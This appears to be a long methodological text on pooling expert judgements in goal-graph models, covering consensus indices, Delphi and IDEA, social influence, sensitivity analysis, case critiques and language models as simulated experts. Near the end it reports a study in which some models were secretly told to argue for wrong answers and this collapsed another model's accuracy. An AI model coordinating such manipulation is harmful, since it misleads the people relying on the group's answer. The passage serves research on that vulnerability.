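Before accepting the pooled weights, the Kyiv procedure checks how well the estimates agree. For each sub-goal, the software collects the weights from all the experts' trees, rounds them to a scale with a fixed number of grades, and makes a histogram. It then calculates a "double-entropy" index from two sets of shares:

- Q, the share of the estimates on each grade that has any
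- P, the relative sizes of the gaps between those grades, with one extra gap to bring the total to a fixed length

The entropy of a set of shares is −Σ p ln p. It is zero if one share is 100% and highest if all the shares are equal. The software rescales both entropies to run from 0 to 1 and calculates

agreement = 1 − (H*(P) + H*(Q))/2

Suppose there are nine estimates on a nine-grade scale, with six on one grade and three on another. The index is 0.86 if the two grades are next to each other and 0.36 if they are at opposite ends of the scale. Entropy Q is the same in both cases because the estimates divide six to three, so the gaps account for the whole difference in the index.

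The procedure accepts the weights if the index is above 0.7 for every sub-goal. Tsyganok and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is based on practical experience, and that deriving it mathematically would take separate research. The outcome can also depend on the choice of index because, according to *Numerical Analysis of Consensus Measures within Groups*, a set of ratings can score lowest on one measure of consensus and very high on another.

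The index also doesn't distinguish between one expert's contradictions and disagreement among consistent experts, because the histogram contains every tree from every expert and spreads out in both cases. An expert can quickly correct a slip, but a disagreement may need a discussion, so the engineer should look at each expert's weights separately before deciding what to do about a low score.

### Votes that go in a circle

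Experts who can't give ratios may still be able to rank projects. But majority votes on rankings can be circular, even if every expert is consistent. Suppose three members of the road panel rank three projects as follows.

| | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway engineer | Roundabout | Cameras | Lighting |
| Police officer | Cameras | Lighting | Roundabout |
| Emergency doctor | Lighting | Roundabout | Cameras |

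Two of the three experts rank the roundabout above the cameras, two rank the cameras above the lighting, and two rank the lighting above the roundabout. This cycle is called Condorcet's paradox, and it lets whoever sets the order of the votes choose the result. If the panel votes on the roundabout and the cameras first, then on the winner against the lighting, the lighting wins. If it starts with the cameras and the lighting, the roundabout wins.

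Dodonov and colleagues describe two other ways to combine rankings. Borda's method adds up each item's positions, and Kemeny's finds the ranking that reverses as few of the experts' pairwise preferences as possible. Here Borda's method gives every project a total of 6, and Kemeny's produces a three-way tie. A tie at least shows the council that the rankings don't determine a winner.

*An Unifying Theory for Social Choice and Synergitic Group Decision Making* (Peniwati, 1999) states that, by Arrow's impossibility theorem, there is generally no rational way to derive a group choice from rankings of more than two options. Ratios between options contain more information than rankings. If each expert's ratios are consistent, the pooled ratios are too, so the group cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

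For example, suppose the highway engineer thinks each project has three times the effect of the next, while the other two experts think it has twice the effect. The pooled weights are then 0.38 for the roundabout, 0.33 for the cameras and 0.29 for the lighting. The roundabout ranks first because the highway engineer gave larger ratios. That is reasonable if the ratios are sincere, but it also lets an expert gain influence by exaggerating.

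### Going back to the experts

When the agreement index is too low, the knowledge engineer asks the expert with the most outlying answer to move it towards the pooled ratio. The software then recalculates the index, and the engineer repeats the request until the index is high enough for every sub-goal.

If the experts cooperate, the procedure will produce agreement, but partly because it asks for agreement. It also puts the most pressure on an expert who is right when the others are wrong. If only the emergency doctor has seen how often drivers fall asleep at night, the doctor's answers on night traffic will be the outliers.

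A more neutral approach is to ask both the outlier and someone near the middle for their reasons, show these to the whole panel without names, and let anyone revise their estimate. The engineer should show all the estimates as well as the average, because an average of 4 could come from five answers of about 4 or from a mix of high and low ones. Participants in the *Crowd control* experiments gave more weight to other people's estimates when these were further from their own, and when they were higher rather than lower. But some earlier studies found that people discount very distant estimates, so the effect of showing an average is hard to predict.

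Extra rounds of feedback soon stop improving the estimates. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people estimated proportions, saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first revision and to 9.8 after the second. One round of feedback would probably be enough for most of the road panel's questions, with another if a new argument has come up. Stopping when the experts no longer want to change their answers makes more sense than stopping when they agree.

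### Delphi, IDEA and open discussion

The Kyiv procedure has no discussion stage. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a newer method related to Delphi, includes one but keeps the estimates private.

| Method | What the experts do | Where the final figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answer alone, see an anonymous summary, answer again, usually for two or more rounds | The average or median of the last round |
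| IDEA | Answer alone, compare and discuss the answers, answer again alone | The average of the second answers |
| Open discussion | Talk until they settle on an answer | The group's agreement |

IDEA uses range questions like those that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* explains that because the answers are averaged, nobody has to accept a consensus. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to choose emerging issues in biotechnology and kept the scores anonymous in both rounds. The organisers used the discussion to clear up ambiguous terms and share information, not to reach agreement.

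Delphi has the longest record. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that it was more accurate than a simple average of first estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, it was more accurate in five cases and less accurate in one, with two ties. Most of these studies used simplified versions of the method, often with students, so they are weaker evidence about how well it works with specialists.

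Delphi's advantage over meetings may be small. Graefe and Armstrong (2011) asked 227 people ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. They found no significant overall difference in accuracy between Delphi, face-to-face meetings, nominal groups and prediction markets, in which people bet on the answers. Delphi did better than the meetings on two questions and about as well on the other eight. No participant had special information to share, so the experiment left out one of the main reasons to hold a discussion.

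*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a test in which 76 participants in eight groups forecast 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual forecasts, and the second round improved them further. In the replication study, five groups of five people judged whether 25 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work, and about 84% of their judgements were correct. These results are encouraging, but neither study compared IDEA with an ordinary meeting of similar people. Both studies also used outcomes that someone could later check, unlike impact coefficients.

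The road panel could use IDEA with little extra work. Each expert would give a range for every ratio, such as "between 1.5 and 4 times, most likely 2", and the panel would discuss only the ratios where the experts' ranges barely overlap.

### Social pressure

Averaging works best if the experts' errors are independent, which they no longer are once the experts have seen one another's answers. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* states that the estimates should be spread symmetrically around the true value so that the errors cancel out.

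In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to answer six factual questions, mostly about Switzerland, five times each. Between rounds, some students saw no other answers, some saw the average, and some saw every answer. Seeing other people's answers brought the estimates closer together without making the group's average significantly more accurate. The students also became more confident. A panel whose estimates have converged can therefore look much more reliable than it is.

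Farrell replied in the same year that the individual students had become more accurate, because those with very poor first answers moved towards the middle. Both findings can be true, but the original one matters more here because the model uses only the pooled estimate. Farrell's matters more if the council asks one expert for advice.

Later experiments suggest that a group's structure affects its accuracy. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had people exchange estimates through networks. When everyone had equal influence, the group average became more accurate, because people with better first estimates changed them less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) suggests that the effect of exchanging estimates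 also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. For example, if most people start out too low, a few high estimates may correct the group or may look like mistakes.

Dominant members are a problem partly because they make the panel's estimate depend too much on one person's errors. Confidence can have a similar effect. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that people can make their predictions worse after seeing how confident others are. If the police officer speaks first and sounds certain, the doctor may give up a better estimate.

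Anonymity only partly prevents experts from conforming. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two reasons people conform: they may believe that others know more, or they may feel uncomfortable standing apart. Leaving names off the estimates reduces the discomfort, but an expert who sees four similar answers may still conclude that the others know more. Collecting every expert's private estimates before sharing any of them at least preserves what each expert first thought. The engineer can then pool each round separately and see how much the feedback changed the result.

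### Information that only one expert has

People who discuss a question tend to talk about what they all know already. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best according to the full set of facts. When every member had all the facts, more than 80% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member received only some of the best candidate's good points, though the four together had all of them. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

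Experts on a mixed panel come from different fields, so each estimate reflects only part of the information, and averaging the estimates doesn't solve this problem. Before the discussion, the knowledge engineer can ask each expert to write down one or two facts that the others may not know, then circulate the list. For example, if the night bus operator reports that a third of drivers on one road are going home from the same factory, everyone can take this into account when estimating the effect of night traffic.

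### When to report a disagreement

Suppose that after a discussion, half the panel still gives lower speeds, safer junctions and night traffic 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 of the influence, while the other half gives them 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15. The pooled coefficients are 0.51, 0.32 and 0.17, which nobody on the panel believes. The coefficient for night traffic is higher than the 0.15 everyone gave because the software rescales the geometric means to add up to 1.

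Suppose a camera programme would achieve 0.4 of the goal for speeds, and a set of roundabouts would achieve 0.5 of the goal for junctions. Multiplying each fraction by its coefficient gives the following contributions.

| | Cameras | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the panel | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| The other half | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Pooled | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The pooled result would show the cameras as slightly better. The panel members think one project is at least twice as good as the other, but they disagree about which. The council needs to know this before spending the money, and might decide to try both on a small scale or pay for a study of past crashes.

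If both sets of coefficients put the projects in the same order, the engineer can use the pooled figures and mention the difference in a note. If the order changes, the report to the council should give both results, how many experts support each, their reasons, and what evidence would settle the disagreement. If the two halves meant different things by "safer junctions", the engineer should instead reword the question and ask everyone again.

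## Calculating the effect on the main goal

Once the graph has its coefficients, signs and delays, the software can calculate how far any set of projects would advance the main goal. A user enters a degree of achievement for each project, from 0 (not started) to 1 (complete), and the software works up the graph one level at a time.

### The formula

For each goal, the software multiplies every sub-goal's degree of achievement by its impact coefficient and adds the results. If there are several compatibility groups, it does this for each one and keeps the highest total. Tsyganok and colleagues convert this total, D, into the goal's own degree of achievement as follows, where T is the goal's threshold and N is the combined size of its negative coefficients.

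| Value of D | Degree of achievement |
|---|---|
| Below T | 0 |
| Equal to T | T |
| Between T and 1 − N | f(D), a function that the modeller chooses |
| 1 − N or more | 1 |

The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1, so the positive coefficients add up to 1 − N, which is the upper limit of D. D reaches that limit only if every helpful sub-goal is complete and nothing harmful has happened.

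The road panel's pooled coefficients are 0.602 for lower speeds (A), 0.265 for safer junctions (B) and −0.133 for more night-time traffic (C). Suppose that speeds have fallen as planned, half of the junction work is complete, and night traffic has grown by the full 20%:

D = 0.602 × 1 + 0.265 × 0.5 − 0.133 × 1 = 0.60

The limit is 1 − 0.133, or 0.867. The threshold is zero, and the function chosen for this example is f(D) = D/0.867, so the score rises linearly from 0 to 1. The main goal's degree of achievement is then 0.69.

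The main goal scores 1 when all three factors turn out as well as possible, even if that would prevent only 18 of the 20 deaths the council wants to prevent. The council therefore should not read 0.69 as 69% of the way to halving road deaths. It can use the score to compare projects, but it needs the original figures to forecast deaths.

### Rating a project

A project's rating is how much the main goal's score falls when every project in the comparison except that one is complete. To keep the example short, suppose A and B are single projects and night traffic grows whatever the council does.

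| | D | Main goal | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both complete | 0.734 | 0.85 | |
| Without lower speeds | 0.132 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Without safer junctions | 0.469 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

These ratings assume complete projects. Half of the junction work adds only 0.15, so a council that can afford only half should rate that version.

A project further down the graph can reach the main goal by several paths. Dodonov and colleagues explain that its weight is the product of the coefficients along each path, added up over all the paths. If speed cameras have 40% of the influence on speeds and 30% of the influence on junctions, their weight is 0.4 × 0.602 + 0.3 × 0.265, or 0.32. Dividing by 0.867 gives a rating of 0.37. This shortcut works only if the graph has no thresholds and every function is a straight line.

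When goals have thresholds, removing one project at a time can credit several projects with the same effect. Suppose four night bus routes contribute 0.25 each, and the bus network has no effect below 0.8. Removing any one route lowers the total to 0.75, so each route gets credit for the whole network. Zybin (2017), in *The Efficiency Estimate Method for Formation of Complex Security Information Programs*, avoids this by also removing a set of interdependent projects together and rating them as a unit.

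Incompatible projects have the opposite problem. Suppose the comparison includes both the roundabout and the traffic lights at the station junction, and all the impacts are positive. The coefficients in each compatibility group add up to 1, so each group scores 1 when its projects are complete. If the software removes the roundabout, the group with the traffic lights still scores 1, so the roundabout's rating is zero. The traffic lights get zero for the same reason. The engineer therefore has to leave out one design while rating the other. Even then, "safer junctions" can reach 1 with either design, so the panel has to say separately which one would save more lives.

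Because of these effects, the projects with the highest individual ratings also may not be the best package for a fixed budget. Tsyganok and colleagues search for a good package with a genetic algorithm, which starts with 50 ways of dividing the money, then repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. It stops when the result has not changed for 50 rounds. On small problems, it found the same answer as checking every possibility. The researchers accept a division that may not be the best possible because expert estimates are too rough to justify that much precision.

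### Delays, loops and other factors

An impact counts as zero until its delay has passed, and then counts in full. For a project, Tsyganok and colleagues add the time it takes to carry out the work to the delay. Ratings therefore change only when a delay ends.

The software can also add up a project's rating over time. Suppose a quick project has a rating of 0.2 from the end of the first year, and a slow one has a rating of 0.5 from the end of the fourth. After five years, the slow project has the higher rating, but the quick one has the higher total, 0.8 against 0.5. The totals are equal after six years. The council has to decide whether it wants fewer deaths in the fifth year or fewer over all five years.

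If the graph has a loop, the software repeats the calculation until a goal's score changes by less than a set amount. Suppose slower traffic encourages walking, and more pedestrians make drivers slow down. Enforcement has 70% of the influence on speeds and walking has 30%. Speeds have half of the influence on walking, and the other half currently contributes nothing. With enforcement complete, the score for speeds goes from 0.70 to 0.805, 0.821 and 0.823, and settles at 0.824.

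Some loops never settle. If the council cuts police patrols whenever the score for speeds passes 0.8, and the score drops below 0.8 without patrols, the calculation will switch between the two states indefinitely. Zybin notes that the procedure ends only under certain stability conditions, so the engineer should check any loop that contains a threshold or a negative impact.

Tsyganok and colleagues also recommend adding an "other factors" node wherever the listed sub-goals do not sufficiently determine a goal. This node has no incoming arrows, so the software can start there if loops give every other goal an incoming arrow. On the road panel, giving other factors 20% of the influence would reduce the ratings of lower speeds from 0.69 to 0.54 and safer junctions from 0.31 to 0.24. Lower speeds would still rank above safer junctions, but the council could see that much depends on things outside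 the model. Someone still has to decide how favourable these other factors will be, and it would be sensible to try both a low and a high value.

### What adding up leaves out

Adding up impacts assumes that each sub-goal has the same effect whatever happens to the others. Suppose that lower speeds would prevent 30% of the city's 40 road deaths, and safer junctions would prevent 20% of those that remain. Together, the two measures would leave 40 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 22.4 deaths, so the council would miss its target of 20. Adding the percentages would give a 50% reduction, which wrongly implies that the council would meet the target.

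Sub-goals can also reinforce each other. For example, a lower speed limit and speed cameras may each achieve little without the other. A threshold can roughly represent this by requiring both before the goal above them counts. Cases where either of two measures is enough are harder to represent. *Usage of Decision Support Systems for Conflicts Modelling* treats the sub-goals of one goal as a logical "or", but if two sub-goals each have a coefficient of 0.5, completing one gives 0.5 rather than 1.

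Diminishing returns are another problem. The first cameras in a city probably go to the worst roads, so the second half of the programme will save fewer lives than the first. A curved function f can represent this for a goal as a whole. If only one sub-goal has diminishing returns, the curve has to apply to that sub-goal instead.

Dodonov and colleagues write that social systems have properties their separate parts lack, and that researchers need to analyse them as a whole. The goal graph does this only as far as its arrows, thresholds and loops capture the interactions. A simple check is to ask the panel about a few combinations. If the experts think that cameras and roundabouts together would achieve much less than the model calculates, the engineer should put them under a new intermediate goal with its own function.

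### The Academy of Sciences

The Kyiv group applied the calculation to the suspected smear campaign, with its 15 components, against the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine. The academy's funding had been falling, and Dodonov and colleagues assumed a media campaign was the cause. For each year, the analysts searched online stories about each component for bursts that rose and fell in a pattern they considered typical of a campaign. They counted a component as complete if it had such a burst and as zero if it didn't.

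| Period | Score for the campaign | Difference from the 2013–2015 mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.380 | −16% |
| 2014 | 0.404 | −11% |
| 2015 | 0.571 | +26% |
| 2016, to 15 December | 0.439 | −3% |

The mean for the first three years is 0.452. The 2016 score was within 3% of that mean, so Dodonov and colleagues concluded that a campaign could have damaged the academy that year.

This conclusion is weak. None of the three years used to calculate the mean was within 10% of it, so by the same test none of them would have counted as a campaign year. If a higher score means a stronger campaign, the sensible test is whether a new score is above some level, and 0.439 is below the mean. Three values, ranging from 0.380 to 0.571, are also too few to tell an unusual year from an ordinary one.

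More importantly, the analysts assumed from the start that there was a campaign. They had no comparison with years without a campaign, or with institutions that nobody was attacking. A score close to the average shows that the year's stories followed a similar pattern to those of earlier years, which could also happen if journalists were reporting on real problems at the academy.

*From Open Source Intelligence to Decision Making* (Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk, 2019) extended the series to mid-2019. The experts included staff of the academy's own institutes, who knew the academy well but had an interest in blaming outsiders for its loss of funding. The score was 0.441 for the whole of 2016, 0.760 for 2017 and 0.515 for 2018. For 2019 up to 10 July it was 0.244, which the researchers doubled to 0.489 to estimate the full year. This was within 5% of the new mean of 0.512, and they concluded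 that a campaign had quite probably harmed the academy.

Doubling a half-year score is not a valid way to get a full-year score, because the score cannot exceed 1 and a half-year score of 0.6 would become 1.2. In the new figures, the highest score was for 2017, but the academy's funding rose by 38% in 2018. This counts against using the score to predict funding. It does not rule out a campaign, since the academy's share of the state budget fell in 2017 and the government may have had other reasons for the increase. A better test would be to score several institutions, including some whose budgets grew, before finding out what happened to their funding.

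### Counting documents about Brexit

In the Academy case, the experts at least judged how important each component was. For their Brexit model, Dodonov and colleagues used document counts instead. The seven topic ratings add up to 1:

| Topic | Rating |
|---|---|
| Immigration and refugees | 0.364 |
| Differences between EU and British standards | 0.177 |
| Differences between EU and British laws | 0.143 |
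| Growth in foreign trade | 0.109 |
| Extra taxes | 0.084 |
| Sales quotas | 0.080 |
| Unemployment | 0.043 |

The counts are a doubtful measure of impact. One widely read story could influence more people than a hundred copies of an agency report, and articles on a topic can argue for either side. The results also depend on how the analysts wrote the searches. They narrowed searches on specific topics by also requiring terms from the level above, and widened searches on vague topics by accepting any term from the level below.

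The choice of sources is another difficulty. The analysts used InfoStream, a monitoring system that covered 10,000 sources in Russian, Ukrainian and English, according to *The automatic detection of the information operations event basis* (2018). The paper also describes a separate InfoStream search that found 43,697 documents on Brexit from June and July 2016. Britain voted on 23 June, so more than half of that period came after the vote. Counts from such a collection could measure media coverage of Brexit, but not what persuaded British voters.

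Document counts might still be useful as a first guess. To test them, the engineer could ask a few experts to compare three or four of the topics, or check the ratings against surveys of voters' reasons. If the results differed widely, the counts would be a poor substitute for the panel.

### How errors build up

The software multiplies the coefficients along each path, which also compounds their errors. If a path has three arrows, the project's weight will be 73% too high if each coefficient is 20% too high (1.2³ = 1.73), and 49% too low if each is 20% too low. Independent errors partly cancel out, so three errors of about 20% would typically combine to about 35%. The errors will not be independent if the experts share a mistaken belief about road safety.

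An error near the top of the graph affects more projects than one lower down. If the coefficient for lower speeds is too high, the estimated effect of every project under it is also too high, although the order of projects within the branch stays the same. The engineer should therefore spend more of the panel's time on the top-level comparisons.

Small differences in the final ratings mean little. Andriichuk, Yuzefovych and colleagues (2023) rated 29 threats to Ukraine's energy security to five decimal places. In their pessimistic scenario, inefficient technology (0.02949) ranks just above cyberattacks (0.02948). Comparing scenarios is more informative. Russian obstruction of Ukraine's connection to European energy networks ranks 13th in the pessimistic scenario and 23rd in the one they consider probable, while the lack of a strategic planning system ranks first or second in all three scenarios.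 A council could therefore rely much more on the ranking for strategic planning than on the ranking for Russian obstruction.

### Running a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis changes the numbers in a model to see whether the conclusion changes. The engineer can start with the two highest-rated projects and ask how large an error would reverse their order. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* applies this idea to two ways of finding the cause of a mechanical fault. It allows for larger and larger errors in the expert's estimates of failure rates and test costs, and finds that the preferred method keeps its lead until the errors reach a factor of about 2.5.

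On the road panel, the coefficient for lower speeds is 2.27 times that for safer junctions. Their order would reverse if the first were too high by a factor of just over 1.5 and the second too low by the same factor. All three experts said that lower speeds had at least twice the impact, so the disagreement within the panel is not large enough to reverse the order, though an error shared by all three could be.

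Next, the engineer can change all the coefficients at once. The software multiplies each by a random factor, rescales the groups, calculates the ratings, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the errors are independent and typically a factor of 1.5, lower speeds would still rank above safer junctions about 92% of the time. The spread of the experts' answers sets the minimum error size to try.

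Another useful test is to replace the coefficients with completely random ones. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* describes a test of this kind on a medical diagnosis program. It compared the experts' original probabilities with random ones and with versions containing added noise, on 60 cases with known diagnoses. The council has no known answers, but it can check whether the ranking of projects changes. If the ranking usually stays the same, it depends mainly on the shape of the graph, and the panel's comparisons have added little.

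The shape of the graph also needs testing. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) reviews research, beginning with Belton and Gear, in which adding an option to an analytic hierarchy process model changes the order of the existing ones. The same can happen in a goal graph. Suppose a roundabout has half of the influence on junctions, giving it a weight of 0.5 × 0.265 = 0.133, and a publicity campaign has a fifth of the influence on speeds, giving it a weight of 0.2 × 0.602 = 0.120. If the panel adds another junction project and the roundabout's share drops to 0.4, the roundabout's weight falls to 0.106 and the campaign overtakes it, even though nobody has changed their mind about either project.

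The engineer should therefore repeat the calculation with doubtful sub-goals left out, with different thresholds and functions, and with any disputed sign reversed. *Exact Reasoning Under Uncertainty* recommends using sensitivity analysis to guide how a model is built, as well as to check it at the end. For the road panel, the engineer could first run the calculation with rough coefficients, and the experts could then spend their remaining time on the few numbers that could change the council's choice.

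## Language models as panel members and assistants

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is a program that produces text in reply to written instructions. A knowledge engineer can use one to propose sub-goals, merge the experts' wordings, answer questions as a simulated expert, or moderate a discussion. Researchers have tested simulated experts more thoroughly than the other uses.

### Proposing sub-goals

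The model receives the wording of a goal and returns a list of things that might affect it. In 2023, Tsyganok and colleagues recommended that the engineer use this list to read up on a goal and find sub-goals the panel has missed. They leave the final list to the panel, partly because a model may rank factors by how often texts mention them. They also point out that a model has no access to unwritten knowledge. They cite a study by the Delphi Group, an American consultancy, which estimated that 42% of the knowledge organisations use in their daily work is unwritten.

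The share could be very different for road safety. A model can still be useful without knowing everything, because panels leave out many well-documented items. The engineer should show the model's suggestions only after the experts have written their own lists, since sample items tend to narrow people's thinking.

Tsyganok and colleagues proposed this use without testing it. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) tested something similar in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*. They gave four models legal questions, such as which category a trademark belongs to, along with the possible answers, and had the models list criteria for choosing between the answers. Law students had drawn up criteria for the same types of question. A fifth model then judged which of three ways of instructing the models had produced the list closest to the students'. Instructions that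 took the models through the process one step at a time won 172 of the 300 comparisons. The judge had to pick a winner every time, so this shows which instructions worked best, but not whether any of the lists was good.

### Merging and rewording

To merge duplicates, the model sorts all the experts' wordings into groups with the same meaning. Tsyganok and colleagues found that the groups can be poor unless the engineer specifies how many there should be, but the engineer usually learns that number by sorting the wordings. If the road engineer had asked for four groups instead of five, the model might have put "smoother road surfaces" with "safer junction layouts", and the panel would not have voted on road surfaces separately. The engineer could try several numbers and check any wording that changes groups. Tsyganok and colleagues advise against letting a model choose the best wording in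 each group, because it is hard to write an instruction that defines "best".

In another Kyiv experiment, Andriichuk and colleagues used a GPT-3.5 tool to suggest rewordings of English statements by specialists in information technology and security. Most of the statements had been translated from Ukrainian or Russian. Other specialists compared each suggested rewording with the original.

| Verdict | Suggestions |
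|---|---|
| Reliable, no correction needed | 614 |
| Reliable, small correction needed | 108 |
| Reliable, but no better than the original | 17 |
| Unreliable | 365 |
| Total | 1,104 |

A third of the suggestions distorted the meaning, mainly because the tool mishandled technical terms. In a goal graph, a distorted meaning does more harm than clumsy English. If a model shortens "drivers keep to the speed limit" to "drivers slow down", the panel will estimate the impact of a different sub-goal. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but experts should still approve any change to their wording.

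Newer models have done well at a related task, turning what people write into scores. In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026) used five models, each small enough for one consumer graphics card, to label 474 reviews of four London restaurants. Each model gave every review one of five labels, ten times, and the researchers averaged the labels into a score for each restaurant. They repeated this with three of the models on 600 reviews of twelve restaurants in Madrid.

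Drawing a different sample of reviewers changed the winning restaurant far more often than rerunning the models. With ten runs per review, the models' randomness added at most 4.3% as much variance to the winner's lead as the choice of reviewers did. No restaurant was a clear winner, even by the reviewers' own star ratings. For the road council, this suggests that adding another expert would help more than rerunning the software, although an engineer's reasons are harder to interpret than a restaurant review.

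### Making comparisons as simulated experts

Han and colleagues also had the models carry out the whole analytic hierarchy process, which ends with choosing an answer. The table shows the percentage of 60 legal questions that each model answered correctly.

| Instructions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 68.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Whole process in one instruction | 66.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
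| One step at a time | 43.3 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Separate agents, designed by hand | 36.7 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Separate agents, generated automatically | – | – | 65.0 | 81.7 |

The process lowered accuracy in 12 of the 14 cases. The largest gain, from 73.3% to 81.7%, amounts to five more correct answers. All four models are small or old by current standards, so a stronger model might follow the steps better. A correct answer doesn't show that the weights were right. The researchers also had to discard 12 of the 20 sets of criteria from human students as invalid or inconsistent.

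Research on AI risk compares simulated experts with human ones more directly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks for SaferAI, a non-profit. Each model multiplies factors such as the number of attackers, their chance of success at each step and the damage per attack. The researchers wanted to know how much these factors would rise if attackers had AI systems of a given ability.

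For one ransomware model, nine human experts made estimates using the IDEA protocol, with 50 estimates per expert in a full set. Covering all nine models would have required thousands of estimates, so the researchers also simulated five experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each one, they gave Claude a description of an imaginary specialist (a "persona"), the factor's value without AI, and the hardest task that the attackers' AI could complete. They instructed it to work through the steps of that task, make a first estimate, and give a range before returning a final estimate.

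The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because of these gaps, the human estimates sometimes implied a total increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated ones did. Nobody knows which estimates were more accurate.

Some of the answers were clearly wrong. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although they were told that it could also do everything the weaker one could. One human expert gave a figure one third of the starting value, apparently without noticing that value. Software could flag both kinds of mistake.

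*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) first tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. Five personas predicted how many security tasks an AI agent had completed, given the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks. Guessing the other agents' average gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

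Hiding the agents' names and the task descriptions lowered the correlation between predictions and results from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the three sets, and restoring the names accounted for most of the recovery. The models apparently relied on information about well-known systems in their training data. A city's junctions are much less well known, so the engineer would have to supply crash records and traffic counts. The personas were also overconfident, since their ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

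Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one study, two panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI help, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of the first panel. It must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the second, so the close match depends as much on the choice of panel as on the model. In a study of sea-level rise, both models' central estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 mm, roughly half the human estimate of 120 mm.

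The most useful result for a knowledge engineer is that language models can expose a badly worded question. The ransomware study's briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the amount they pay is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Their written reasons revealed the misunderstanding, and rewording the question brought their answers close to the human ones. The engineer could test every question on a model before the panel meets and reword any that it misinterprets.

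### Moderating the discussion

A model acting as moderator receives the participants' opinions and returns a summary or a proposal. In *Scalable Delphi*, a model summarised the personas' estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without identifying who had made them. A road panel could use the same kind of summary between rounds.

*From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) tested language models as moderators of discussions between people. Thirty Greek students held 75 online sessions in pairs, on questions such as whether people with healthy lifestyles should get priority in health care. The model proposed a joint position. If a participant rejected it, the model asked why and tried again, using one of five strategies, such as clarifying a term or suggesting a compromise.

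The researchers measured how closely the wording of the accepted proposal matched each student's first opinion, on a scale where 1 means identical. ChatGPT 4.0 averaged 0.70, AI21 Jamba 0.61 and Mistral Large 2 0.58. There was no human moderator for comparison. The measure is also a poor fit for a panel, because it gives a lower score to a moderator whose questions lead someone to change a mistaken opinion.

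Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles also describe the "Habermas Machine", a model whose group statements on divisive British political topics won wider agreement than those of human mediators. This is stronger evidence that models can help people agree. But a panel that estimates impacts needs to be accurate, and agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

A model that summarizes a discussion can be swayed by the way people argue. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one model answer factual and reasoning questions after reading the opinions of five others. The researchers secretly instructed some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two of these opponents, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With all five opposed, one model's accuracy fell below 10%. The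 tests mostly used older models, but a newer type that reasons at length before answering was similarly susceptible.

Longer arguments also had more influence. When a single opponent wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, accuracy fell on most tasks, in one case by about 10 percentage points. In the ransomware study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, the human experts' reasons averaged 234 characters and GPT-5.1's averaged 736. On a mixed panel, a model moderator might therefore favour the simulated experts simply because they write more. The engineer should set a length limit for everyone and compare the summary with the original answers.

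### Whether several copies count as several experts

*Automating AI Expert Consensus* (Bell, Longshore and Madachy, 2025), a paper for the US Naval Postgraduate School, considers how language models could fill the roles in seven group methods, including Delphi and the nominal group technique. The paper is conceptual and has no experiment. It suggests imitating the diversity of a human group by using different personas, mixing models, and varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

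Giving a model different personas seems to add little. Lorenz and Fritz found that five personas on the same model gave first estimates 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same persona on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the personas had seen a summary of the first round, the gap between personas on the same model fell to 0.5 points, and the gap between models fell to 4.4.

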